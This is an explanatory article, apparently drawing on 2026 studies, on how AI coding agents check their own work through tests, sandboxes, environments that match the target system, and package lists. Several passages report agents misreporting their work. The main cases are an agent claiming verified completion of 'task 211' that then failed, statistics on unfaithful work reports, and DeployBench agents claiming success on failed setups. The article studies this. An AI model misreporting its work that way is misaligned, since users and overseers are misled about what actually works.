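# How AI agents check their own results: the tests, sandboxes and feedback they need

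## What an agent needs in order to check its own work

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, reads what they return and chooses its next step. Most of the evidence on how agents check their work comes from coding agents, which write programs, run commands and configure systems. These agents usually decide for themselves when a task is finished. To decide well, an agent needs a way to find out whether its result works, including in the place where people will use it.

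In one documented session, a developer asked a coding agent to go back over "task 211" item by item and confirm that the feature was complete and working. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation checklist and the code, carried out an "executable verification", and found 10 of 10 tasks in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because there was no column named `extra_ips`.

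*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this exchange and classifies its cause as "Cannot Determine". The agent may have run its check against a different database, or it may have checked nothing relevant.

The study covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Some are chat histories that developers published with their code, and the rest come from developers who opted in to public logging. A language model searched each session for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed nearly half the candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

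In 22.58% of the episodes that developers complained about, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success when the work was incomplete or unverified. This figure excludes problems that developers fixed themselves without complaining. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became rarer overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That growth was not statistically significant for editor-based or command-line agents when each group was analyzed alone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of a separate sample of 435 work reports.

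In the study, agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 2.99% of the episodes with a visible resolution. The figure was 20.21% for malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the shell or tool exposing such errors immediately.

### An invented example

The following made-up case shows one way an error like the `extra_ips` one can arise. Each step is ordinary, but the case is not a reconstruction of that session.

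A small shop runs a web application that stores its customer records in SQLite, which keeps a database in a single file. Whenever the application starts, it runs a statement that creates a `customers` table if there isn't one already. The owner asks an agent to let customers save a phone number. The agent adds a `phone` column to the statement, adds a box to the form and writes the code that stores the number. Then it writes a test that starts with an empty database, saves a customer with a phone number, reads the record back and checks that it matches what was saved. The test passes, and the agent reports that the feature works.

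The shop's own `customers` table is two years old and has no `phone` column. When the new version starts there, a table of that name already exists, so the statement "simply has no effect (and no error message is returned)", according to the SQLite documentation. The application starts normally, but the first customer to enter a phone number gets an error about a missing column.

The agent reasoned correctly from a false assumption. Its test showed that the code works on a database with the column, but the agent only assumed that the shop's database had that column. Fifty more tests on empty databases would also have passed. An experienced programmer might well have suspected the problem, because old tables are a known source of such errors, but would still have needed to confirm it by listing the columns of the shop's table or trying the new code on a copy of it.

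It was also reasonable for the agent to use an empty database. *Writing and running tests*, part of the manual for the web framework Django, describes the same setup, in which tests use separate, blank databases instead of the production one. This keeps tests from damaging real records, but it also means that they never run against a table from two years ago unless someone adds one.

Some false assumptions about the environment show up much sooner. In another session from Tang and colleagues, an agent joined two commands with `&&`, which Bash allows, on a machine running a version of PowerShell that rejects it. The command failed immediately, the developer passed on the error message, and the agent ran the commands separately. The shop's agent made a similar mistake, but it caused no failure while the agent was still working.

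### The loop and its surroundings

The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. If it responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, and it stops when the model writes a message instead.

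So a message ends the loop, and "the feature works" will end it whether or not the agent has checked anything. Anthropic's *Best practices*, the guide to its coding agent Claude Code, says that without a check the agent can run, "looks done" is the only signal available, and every mistake remains until the user notices it. A wrong result that an agent submits as complete, and that nothing flags, is a *silent miss*. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents then build their work for later requests on top of such misses.

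A program's *environment* is everything it needs to run: operating system, packages, configuration, data, services and hardware. The *target system* is the environment where people will use the finished work. In the invented example, the agent's environment had an empty database and the target system had an old one, and that difference alone caused the failure.

Agents start out with little information about either. According to Bolin, the description of the local environment that Codex puts at the start of a conversation consists of the current folder and the user's shell. Users can add their own instructions. The agent has to look up or assume anything else, and it may have no access to a production database on another machine.

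For this reason, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat success or failure as a property of a whole configuration, S = (M, H, E, U), made up of the model (M), the harness (H), the environment (E), and the user or institution that delegates the task (U). Changing H or E can change the outcome even when M stays the same. They also conclude that verification has to compare the observed state of the environment with the objective, and that asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded is no substitute.

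To observe that state safely, an agent usually works in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what its commands can reach or damage. Claude Code's sandbox, for instance, uses the operating system to restrict access to files and the network. A sandbox can be safe without closely resembling the target system. The phone-number mistake would have gone undetected in a perfectly sealed sandbox with an empty database.

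A *test* runs a program on some input and decides whether the result is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. The review's running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the function returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle has to contain the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, and that fact has to come from somewhere. For most real programs, nobody has a ready list of right answers, a difficulty researchers call the *oracle problem*.

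Teams often put further stages between the agent's sandbox and the users. *Continuous integration* (CI) is a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A *staging environment* is a copy of the target system for trials before release. *Production* is the live system that people use, which for the shop is the target system. But copies drift from their originals. *Dev/prod parity*, part of the Twelve-Factor App guide for web developers, warns against using one database on a developer's machine and another in production, because tiny incompatibilities can make code that passed its tests in development or staging fail in production.

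### Three questions a check can answer

"It works" can mean that the program runs, that it does what the user asked for, or that it does so in the target system. A check that confirms one of these may be no evidence for the others, and many problems with agents' reports come from assuming that it confirms all three.

**Does it run?** The agent needs somewhere to execute the program, which a sandbox provides. The oracle takes almost no work to set up, since a crash or an error message is enough to show that something is wrong. This check is useful but limited, because a program can run without being correct. A leap-year function that returns "true" for every year runs without errors, and the shop's application ran in production until somebody used the new field.

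**Does it do what the user asked for?** Tests check this, but they are only as reliable as their oracle, the source of the expected answers. Suppose an agent wrongly takes every fourth year to be a leap year. It writes a function that returns "true" for 1900 and a test that expects "true", so the test passes despite the error. Mughal and Bilal point out that oracles based on the existing code catch later changes but miss any bug that is already there. The expected answer has to come from outside the code, for example from a written specification.

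The error can also be in the test alone. In one session that Tang and colleagues print, a developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent added one that expected the year 1961 where the existing function returned 1936. The test failed because the expected value was wrong. A failing test shows that the program and the test's expected result disagree, but deciding which to fix takes further evidence.

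Some requests are also loose enough that a program can pass every test and still not be what the user wanted. Another developer in the study asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scrolling and called it pagination, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Tests of the scrolling could all have passed. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* therefore recommends automated tests to help verify functionality and human review to judge whether a solution fits the broader requirements.

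**Does it do so in the target system?** A sandbox test helps answer this only to the extent that the sandbox matches the target system in the respects that matter to the change. For the phone number, the age of one table mattered, while the operating system could have differed in many ways without harm. Because it is often hard to know beforehand which respects matter, evidence from the target system itself, such as error logs, measurements of the running program and complaints from users, is stronger than evidence from a sandbox test.

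Deployment feedback also comes late. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* gives a rough timetable for traditional development, in which CI reports after minutes, a human tester after days, and production after weeks. Deployment feedback covers only what users have done so far, so if a column is missing and only an annual report reads it, the logs may show no errors until the end of the year.

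Applied to the phone-number change, the different checks come out like this:

| Check | Result | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Start the application in a sandbox with an empty database | It starts | The program runs there |
| Run the agent's test on the empty database | Pass | The program stores and returns a phone number if the column exists |
| Repeat the test's steps in a sandbox with a copy of the shop's old table | Error: missing column | The change does not work with the shop's database |
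| Start the new version in production | It starts | The program runs in the target system; phone numbers remain untried |
| Watch the production logs after release | Error at the first saved phone number | The change fails in the target system, and a customer has already met the failure |

Only the trial on a copy of the old table reveals the fault before a customer encounters it. The trial uses the same steps as the test that passed, and the copy needs no customer records because the table's structure is enough to produce the error.

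## Deciding whether the agent must run its work

To run a trial like the one on the shop's old table, somebody has to build an environment where the program runs and keep it working as the project changes. Every run takes time, and the agent has to read the output, which uses tokens, the fragments of text that model providers bill for. An agent that only reads the code and reasons about it avoids most of this. So the first choice is whether the agent needs to run anything, and for ordinary bug fixes the case for doing so is weaker than you'd expect from how common it is.

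### What happened when agents could not run code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first analyzed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Every combination of agent and model ran tests. They did so 8.8 times per task on average, with averages for individual combinations ranging from 2.0 to 18.7.

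Then they varied the agents' access to execution. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5), Codex (with GPT-5.2) and the open-source agent OpenCode (with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model) each attempted the same 200 problems under five sets of rules, which makes 3,000 attempts:

- **Prohibited.** The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were absent. The agent could still read files and run trivial Python commands.
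- **Quota of one or three** (two separate conditions). A test run cost one point and a script 0.3. The agent kept its own accounts and could overspend.
- **Budget-guided.** The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to bear the cost in mind.
- **Unrestricted.** The prompt set no limits.

The benchmark's own tests then graded each *patch*, the set of changes the agent had made to the code. The two extremes came out as follows, on 100 problems from each of two SWE-bench subsets, Lite and Verified:

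| Agent and subset | Solved, prohibited | Solved, unrestricted | Tokens saved by the ban | Time saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | none |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% | 67% |

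For the two commercial agents, free use of execution added 1.25 percentage points on average. None of the six differences is statistically significant, but this does not show that there is no difference. The researchers could formally conclude that the true gap was under five points only for Codex on Verified. With 100 problems per comparison, a gap of three or four points could easily be real.

Codex obeyed the ban almost perfectly, but Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per problem, and roughly half of those gave it a usable pass or fail. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified problems with the harness blocking Claude Code's test commands. Claude Code solved 63 of 100 problems with the commands blocked, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

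Banning execution produced large savings mainly for Claude Code and OpenCode. Codex used several hundred thousand tokens per problem whether or not it ran anything, so a ban hardly changed its cost. For a team using Codex, the main benefit would be not having to maintain an environment for each project.

Allowing only a few runs was also risky. Codex dropped to 68% on Lite with a quota of one run. But OpenCode did best with that quota, solving 14% of problems on Lite and 17% on Verified. With unlimited runs, test output took up much of its limited context, and it produced no patch on nearly half the problems.

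### Why running helped so little

The commercial agents mostly did not need to execute code. On problems they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either case. They made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts, and when that edit was right, running tests could only confirm it.

More worryingly, when the commercial agents failed a problem in both modes and had run a check after their first edit, at least one of their own checks had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the paper counts 58 such failures for Claude Code in one table and 84 in another.

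In the same data, the checks Claude Code ran after its first edit passed 48.6% of the time on problems it solved and 40.7% on problems it failed. For Codex the figures were 51.7% and 55.6%, so its checks passed slightly more often when the patch was wrong. A pass from a check the agent chose was therefore almost no evidence that the patch was right. As in the leap-year problem, an agent that misunderstands the task will tend to choose tests that reflect the same misunderstanding.

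Environment errors, such as missing modules, also spoiled 15% to 18% of Claude Code's runs after the first edit, and about a third of Codex's. The "unrestricted" agents could run code as often as they liked, but the environment often didn't work and the tests often checked the wrong thing. The experiment could therefore considerably understate what agents would gain from execution with a sound environment and good tests.

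Execution didn't help with bigger bugs on Verified. Where the correct fix touched four or more separate places, Claude Code solved 46% of the problems without execution and 23% with it. But there were only 13 such problems, so the difference is six solved against three, which is too small to conclude that running tests makes agents worse at hard bugs.

### How far the result carries

The problems come from projects like Django, Flask, Requests and SymPy, which appear many times in any coding model's training data. Lin and colleagues checked whether the agents were reciting memorized patches by comparing each agent's patches across the two modes. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which counts against rote memory. But a model can be familiar with Django without remembering a particular patch. That familiarity is what makes reading the code sufficient,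 and an agent working on a company's private code doesn't have it.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in a broader comparison, which tested four models on three sets of problems, one of them covering several programming languages. Each model worked once in an environment prepared for the project and once in a bare Linux installation with only the code. Without the prepared environment, success fell by 7.1 points on average and by 13.9 at worst. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, lost only 3 to 4 points on each set, while a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 59.6% to 50.2% on Verified. The agents could still issue any command in the bare installation, so the comparison measures the value of a prepared environment, not of execution itself.

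A reasonable estimate is that execution adds a few percentage points when a strong model fixes one bug. *ExecCritic* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 67.6% to 70.9%, when an agent revised its patches against generated tests. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the two commercial agents used models from late 2025, and OpenCode used one from 2024. Newer models may need execution less because they reason better, or gain more from it because they choose better tests. These experiments don't show which.

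Another reason to run code is to show the user which answers are wrong, which a success rate doesn't do. Claude Code got roughly a third of these problems wrong in either mode. Running nothing doesn't help the user identify those failures, but the checks these agents chose for themselves didn't help either.

### Tasks where running matters more

*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) translates whole projects into another programming language, a very different job from a one-edit bug fix. It divides the work among four agents. An analyzer studies the original project, a planner sets the order of work, and a translator writes the new code and tests. A validator runs the tests, adds more for functions that the existing ones miss, and sends failures back for repair. On 118 projects averaging about 2,000 lines, the translations passed 86.5% of tests that the agents had not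 seen.

The researchers then removed one agent at a time. Removing the validator lowered the score the most, by 30.3 points, compared with 25.3 for the planner and 22.7 for the analyzer.

That last number comes from removing a separate checker and the repair loop around it. Without the validator, the translator could still run code, and it checked its work in the same context as its translating. The researchers tested no version in which nothing ran, so the number doesn't show how much execution helps. They also ran each configuration only once.

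Compiling and running translated code exposes mistakes that are hard to find by reading. In one project, a rival agent translated a C function called `writechar` into Rust, then passed it an integer in some places and a character in others. C allows this, but the Rust compiler rejects it. In another, a rival system turned a Java class into a Python class that raised an error whenever anything tried to create an instance. Most of the test classes needed that class, and only 66 of the project's 381 tests ran. A reader could spot either mistake, but only by looking in the right place among thousands of new lines. A compiler or a first test run finds them immediately. The old program can also supply the right answer for any input, so the agent can check its translation against the original.

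Repairs made after a failed check can also do damage. In *AgentModernize* (2026), a system for rewriting legacy software, a validator's feedback barely changed the average score. It raised one scenario's score from 0 to 53.3% but cut another's from 75.8% to 12.1%, because the corrections broke working code.

Giving an agent the means to run its program doesn't guarantee that it will. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build the same small task-management service in TypeScript, 15 times each, with a tool for running commands. The share of attempts in which each model ran its own demonstration program at least once varied enormously:

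| Model | Ran its own program |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% |

Canedo treats this rate as a proxy for capability, which seems too strong. Haiku ran its program more often than GPT-5 but got lower quality scores, and Flash, which never ran anything, scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores also came from a model that judged the design and completeness of the code, so they don't show how many of the unrun programs were broken. The comparison covers only one application, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, if a task needs a run, the harness should carry it out or require it, because the model may stop without doing it.

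Running a program does not always show an agent why it failed. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs for flying robots that handle objects and tested them in simulation. They succeeded in 31.7% of cases with terminal feedback and 48.3% with an execution trace. When they could also choose new camera views and nudge objects to diagnose failed attempts, they succeeded in 75%.

### Judging a patch without running it

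If a patch exists but there is no environment to run it in, a model can still act as the *verifier* (whatever checks a result and returns a verdict) by reading the code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that this avoids the setup, but the verdict can be less reliable and may reflect the code's style instead of its function. Results reported in 2026 range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, and they depend a lot on what the model is shown.

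Short, self-contained programs are the easiest to check without running them. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model simulates the Python interpreter step by step to predict whether tests will pass. On MBPP, a collection of small Python exercises, its precision and recall exceeded 98%.

In real projects, it is harder to tell what code will do by reading it. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, where two patches were meant to print the last two digits of years before 1000. One used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. For the year 476, both appear to give "76", and a model reasoning freely declared them equivalent. But that Django file defines its own function named `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes, as running it once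 would have shown.

Ugare and Chandra got the right answer by making the model fill in a form. The model has to state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before it reaches a conclusion. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, this raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 patches by a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93% accuracy. Its remaining errors came from code paths it hadn't fully traced, library functions whose behavior it guessed from their names, and differences it noticed but dismissed.

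For the 93% result, however, the model could read the tests and the *reference patch*, the developers' own correct fix. That suits a benchmark or a training run, but someone checking new work has no correct fix to compare it with.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a reference patch. The models could read the project and the tests, but had to predict whether a patch would pass without running anything. The problems came from newer projects, and half the patches were good, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 got between 66% and 71% right, depending on the method and the problem set, which is too unreliable to base a release on. Ugare and Chandra's form, one of the methods tested, scored 69% on both sets despite the newer model. The drop from 93% isn't all due to the missing reference, since He and colleagues chose problems on which similar-looking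 attempts had both passed and failed.

Weaker models did worse because they approved nearly everything. With a plain prompt, MiniMax M2.5 was right 47.5% of the time on the harder set and almost never caught a bad patch, so its approval added almost no evidence beyond the agent's own claim of success.

Imperfect verdicts can be good enough for training, where errors partly average out. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to judge patches by exploring the project, again with access to a reference patch. It ranked a correct patch above a wrong one about 81% of the time on Verified and 72% on a multilingual set. A coding agent trained with its verdicts as the reward solved 62.0% of Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained on real test results. The judge still depended on execution, because it had learned from patches labeled right or wrong based on earlier test runs.

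He and colleagues also show what running code adds when it is possible. They gave an agent 475 places where automatic code analyzers suspected a crash from a missing value. For each one, the agent had to write a small program that triggered the crash, and the harness ran the program and checked that it failed at the suspected line. This confirmed 293 of the suspected crashes. The other 182 remain unresolved, because failing to trigger a crash doesn't prove that none exists.

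The control test used 142 pairs of programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. The harness confirmed every real fault. The agent still submitted supposed crashes for 138 of the 142 repaired versions, and the harness rejected all of them.

### Choosing by kind of task

The rows below on databases and on speed and security are based more on reasoning than on experiments, though Lin and colleagues also name performance and security work as likely exceptions to their result. The last column matters even when a sandbox run succeeds, as it did for the shop.

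| Kind of task | What reading can settle | What needs a run | What needs the target system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bug in a well-known codebase | Which file to change, and often the fix itself | Whether the fix passes tests that the agent did not choose | Whether the bug depends on local data or settings |
| Reviewing a patch with no reference fix | Plain mistakes and missing pieces | The verdict itself | Behavior with real data and connected services |
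| Translating a project | Structure, names and replacement libraries | Whether it compiles and agrees with the old program | Speed, and behavior with connected services |
| Building a new application | Whether the specified parts are there | Whether it starts and the parts work together | Whether it serves its actual users |
| Investigating a suspected crash | Which lines look dangerous | Whether some input triggers the crash | Whether real use ever produces that input |
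| Changing a database or cloud configuration | Syntax and intent | Whether the change works on a faithful copy | Existing data, permissions and current state |
| Improving speed or security | Likely causes | Measurements, or a working attack in a sandbox | Performance under real load, and actual exposure |
| Controlling a robot | Errors in the program's logic | The outcome in simulation | The outcome with real objects |

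## Building an environment that matches the target system

An agent that has to run its work needs an environment built to resemble the target system, and it often builds that environment itself.

Most teams build these environments as containers. A *container image* is a saved copy of an operating system's files, packages and settings, and a *container* is a running instance of that image, separate from the rest of the machine. Docker, the best-known container tool, builds an image from a list of commands called a *Dockerfile*. A project's *manifest*, such as `requirements.txt` in Python, lists the packages it needs.

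The work goes in this order:

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the target's versions, services, data shape and hardware | The environment works but resembles the wrong system |
| 2. Pin each dependency to an exact version | Two builds from the same list contain different software |
| 3. Build from a clean image, using only the list | The program relies on something that nobody listed |
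| 4. Run a version of the program that already works | The environment is broken, and the agent blames its own change |
| 5. Save the image | A failed experiment leaves damage that spoils later runs |
| 6. Repeat the final check in a second clean copy | The result depends on a repair that nobody wrote down |

### Recording the target and pinning versions

If anyone can access the target system, they should take the record from it. For the shop, the record would include the versions of the programming language and SQLite, the columns of the `customers` table, roughly how many rows it has, and any outside service the application calls. It doesn't need the customers' names. It should also include the hardware, because many packages have different builds for different hardware. For example, a machine-learning library built only for ordinary processors will install and import on a machine with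 a graphics card (GPU) but never use the card.

Without access to the target system, the agent has to work out its requirements from README files, manifests, build scripts and CI settings. In *EnvAgent*, Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) point out that these sources can be incomplete or contradict each other. A manifest may list every Python package but omit a system library that one of them needs.

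A wrong guess can take a while to cause an error. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set up a project called DataHub. The agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. But Node 17 ships with a version of the OpenSSL encryption library that lacks an old hashing method DataHub's web interface needed. The error appeared seven commands later, after the agent had installed more packages on top of the wrong version of Node.

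Pinning means recording the exact version of each package. If a manifest lists only `pandas`, a Python library for data tables, the package manager selects a version at each installation. Two builds a month apart can then differ even though nobody changed the project, which is a common form of *environment drift*. A *lock file* prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including those that other packages depend on.

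An agent that meets a conflict in the lock file may bypass it. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows Repo2Run, an earlier setup agent, doing this on a smart-home project. The project's package manager stopped because the locked versions conflicted. The agent retried similar commands, then switched to a plain `pip install`. The installed versions drifted from the locked ones, and a series of dependency errors followed.

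Asking an agent to write a new package list each time is no better. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had Claude Code do the same programming tasks three times in separate conversations, then compared the package names it listed, ignoring versions. The three lists did not match for any of the 183 combinations of task and language. Together, the three lists named between five and six packages on average, and almost none of those appeared in all three.

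Pinned versions also need updating whenever the target system is upgraded. Otherwise, the environment will keep reproducing the old system.

### Starting from a working version

Once the list is ready, the agent builds the environment from a clean image that contains little more than the operating system and the programming language. Before changing any code, it should run a version of the program that already works in the target system. If that version fails, the cause is the environment or the tests, so the agent has no reason to edit the code. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, environment errors spoiled about a third of Codex's runs after its first edit.

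For the shop, the agent starts the current application on the copy of the old table and saves a customer. This works, so when the new version fails with a missing-column error, the agent knows its own change caused it.

*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, applies a stricter version of this check. It runs each project's tests five times to exclude those whose results vary. For most kinds of task, it also runs the tests before and after applying the developers' own fix. Before the fix, the tests for the bug must fail, since a test that passes with the bug present cannot detect it, and the other tests must pass. After the fix, all of them must pass. A test that still fails may point to a broken environment.

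In everyday work, there is no ready-made fix to compare with, but the agent can run the project's existing tests. It may be unrealistic to expect them all to pass, since large projects often have a few tests that fail for years. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), a system that builds projects automatically, a checking agent accepts a build if most tests pass, including those for the core functions. When people inspected 100 accepted builds, they found that two were incomplete. This standard is still loose for someone whose change affects the failing tests. It is safer to save the list of tests that fail before the change and compare it with the list afterwards.

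A new program has no earlier version, but a few lines of code that connect to the same database and use the same main packages can take the place of one.

### Saving the image and rebuilding it

Once the working version runs, the agent saves the image so that it can return to that state later. Undoing a bad installation by hand is hard because removing a package doesn't restore the versions of other packages that it replaced. The damage may also go unnoticed for several steps. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a stack of container snapshots and let their agent go back past several attempts at once. Li and colleagues save a checkpoint after each stage of the setup, such as installing system packages or choosing a language version. In the DataHub case, their method returns to the point just before Node was set up and keeps everything earlier. Their agent rarely needed to go back that far,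 but it succeeded in 14 of the 20 runs in which it did.

A saved image also preserves any changes the agent made along the way, such as a variable it set, a file it moved or a package left in a cache. The image can therefore work even when nobody could rebuild it from the written instructions. So the last step is to create a second environment from those instructions alone and repeat the final check there.

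Li and colleagues measured how much this step catches. Their system normally writes every successful repair back into the setup script. For comparison, they ran a variant that repaired the live container and left the script as it was:

| | Repairs written back | Repairs made only in the live container |
|---|---|---|
| Setup passes in the live container | 52 of 54 projects | 36 of 54 |
| Script passes again in a clean container | 52 | 20 |
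| Rebuilt environment passes the benchmark's own check | 49 | 14 |

Without the second environment, the variant would have counted 16 extra projects as finished. In the last row, even with every repair written down, three environments rebuilt correctly but failed a check that the agent hadn't written.

A second clean copy shows that the instructions are complete, but not that they describe the right system. Two clean copies of the shop's application, each with an empty database, would give the same results for the phone numbers even if the real system gave different ones.

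### Declared, installed and loaded packages

Gaps in a package list are easier to find if one compares three lists. Vangala and Malik define them like this:

- **Declared**: the packages that the agent's first manifest names.
- **Installed**: the packages that the package manager reports once the project finally installs.
- **Loaded**: the packages whose files the program opens while it runs. A tracing tool collects these by watching the program's requests to the operating system.

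A package is *phantom* if the agent declared it but the program never loads it, *hidden* if the program loads it but the agent never declared it, and *unused* if it is present after installation but never loaded. The paper calls unused packages bloat.

Suppose the manifest contains one line, `pandas`. To install it, `pip` also fetches five packages that pandas depends on: `numpy`, `python-dateutil`, `pytz`, `tzdata` and `six`. One declared package has become six installed ones, an inflation ratio of 6. The paper's example stops there. To fill in the third list, imagine that the program runs and opens files from all of them except `tzdata`:

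| Comparison | Packages | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom: declared but not loaded | none | 0 of 1 declared |
| Hidden: loaded but not declared | `numpy`, `python-dateutil`, `pytz`, `six` | 4 of 5 loaded |
| Unused: installed but not loaded | `tzdata` | 1 of 6 installed |

The program still runs with this hidden dependency, because `pip` installs `numpy` whether or not the manifest mentions it. But nothing in the manifest fixes the version of `numpy`, so a later build may get a different one. A hidden dependency is dangerous when the program loads a package that was already on the machine and that nothing in the manifest would cause to be installed.

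In the study, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each attempted 50 tasks in four languages. The prompt asked for all direct and indirect dependencies, with exact versions. In Python, the manifests named on average 71% of the packages that the programs loaded, and only about 5% of declared packages were phantoms. In JavaScript, about 49% of declared packages were phantoms, 62% of loaded packages were hidden, and 22% of installed packages went unused. JavaScript projects ended up with about 11 times as many packages as the agent had declared, compared with twice as many in Python and four times as many in Java.

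Phantom packages may not harm the run, but each one has to be updated and checked for security holes. Many were easy to avoid. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the language's standard library, Claude Code still declared at least one outside package 91.8% of the time.

A package that doesn't appear in a trace may still be needed, because the trace covers only one run. If a program uses different libraries in different modes, tracing one mode makes the libraries for the others look like phantoms. Many C++ libraries are also compiled into the program, so it never opens their files when it runs, which makes the phantom rates for C++ nearly meaningless. A suspected phantom is worth removing only after a clean build without it has passed the tests for every mode.

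### Why the agent's own machine hides the fault

In an earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, the same group (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 prompts to each of three coding agents and tried to run the resulting 300 projects on a freshly reset machine. They installed only what the agent had listed and fixed nothing by hand. Of the 300 projects, 95 (31.7%) failed. The failure rate was 11% in Python, 38% in JavaScript and 56% in Java.

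Missing packages explain only 10.5% of the failures, or about ten projects. Most of the others had faults in the code, such as syntax errors, wrong file paths and uninitialized variables. Another 14 projects ran but needed a database or other outside service to work fully. The 31.7% is therefore a better measure of how often one run in a clean environment would have found a problem than of how often package lists are incomplete.

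The paper also reports that projects declaring three packages needed 37 at run time on average. For JavaScript and Java, however, the researchers took the run-time count from the package manager's list, which includes packages the program may never load. The 2026 study properly traces which packages programs in those languages load, so its lower ratios are better to use.

The researchers could see which packages were missing only because they used a clean machine. A developer's laptop has accumulated packages from old projects, compilers, system libraries and environment variables over years. If an agent's program needs one of these and the manifest doesn't list it, the test still passes on that laptop, and no error reveals the omission. Running the test there again won't help, because the unlisted item is still present.

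Vangala and Malik's C++ results show how large this effect can be. Their clean containers included a compiler but left out the development files for common libraries such as OpenSSL, libcurl and SQLite. Claude Code's first attempt failed on 32 of 50 C++ tasks, and in 28 of those the project needed a system library that the container lacked. Many of these projects would probably have built on a laptop that already had the libraries installed. The same cause was less common with the other agents, explaining 5 of Codex's 28 failures and none of Gemini's 10.

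Once the agent saw the error message, the repair was usually easy, and Claude Code fixed all 28. Over the whole study, first-attempt success ranged from 18% for Claude Code in Java to 96% for Claude Code in JavaScript. After at most ten rounds of repairs based on error messages from a clean container, every agent reached at least 94% in every language.

### How well agents build environments themselves

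Those tasks were small and new. Existing projects are harder, and the most demanding test of them is *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 51 tasks gives an agent a research paper, its code and a fresh Linux machine in the cloud. The agent has to set up the machine so that an experiment from the paper runs. The papers date from 2008 to 2025. The agent must install drivers for the 22 tasks that need a GPU, and five tasks require it to compile and start a custom Linux kernel. Agents may not use Docker, so they can't download a ready-made environment.

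When the agent finishes, a hidden program runs a short version of the paper's experiment and checks the output. The researchers' own setup scripts pass on all 51 tasks, but the best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed only 51.0% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close with 47.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 27.5%. The two weakest were Grok 4.20, at 11.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini, at 7.8%.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent decided to stop rather than running out of time or steps. In 86 of these, it had run a real script or program from the project, but had checked a different or weaker target than the one the task required. In the other 16, it had only imported a package, printed a help text or run a toy example.

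One task concerned AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models with less compute. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's library, wrote a small test with a toy model, saw it pass and recorded "SUCCESS". The hidden check tried to run the project's own training script on 64 examples for three steps, but the script crashed immediately because it needed the `huggingface_hub` package, which the toy model had not required and which was missing.

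In 32 of the 102 cases where an agent stopped early and failed, it honestly reported only partial success. All of these reports came from the two weakest models, which stopped early and failed 70 times and claimed success in 28 of those cases. The three best models did so only 32 times, but they claimed success every time, so their reports gave the user no warning.

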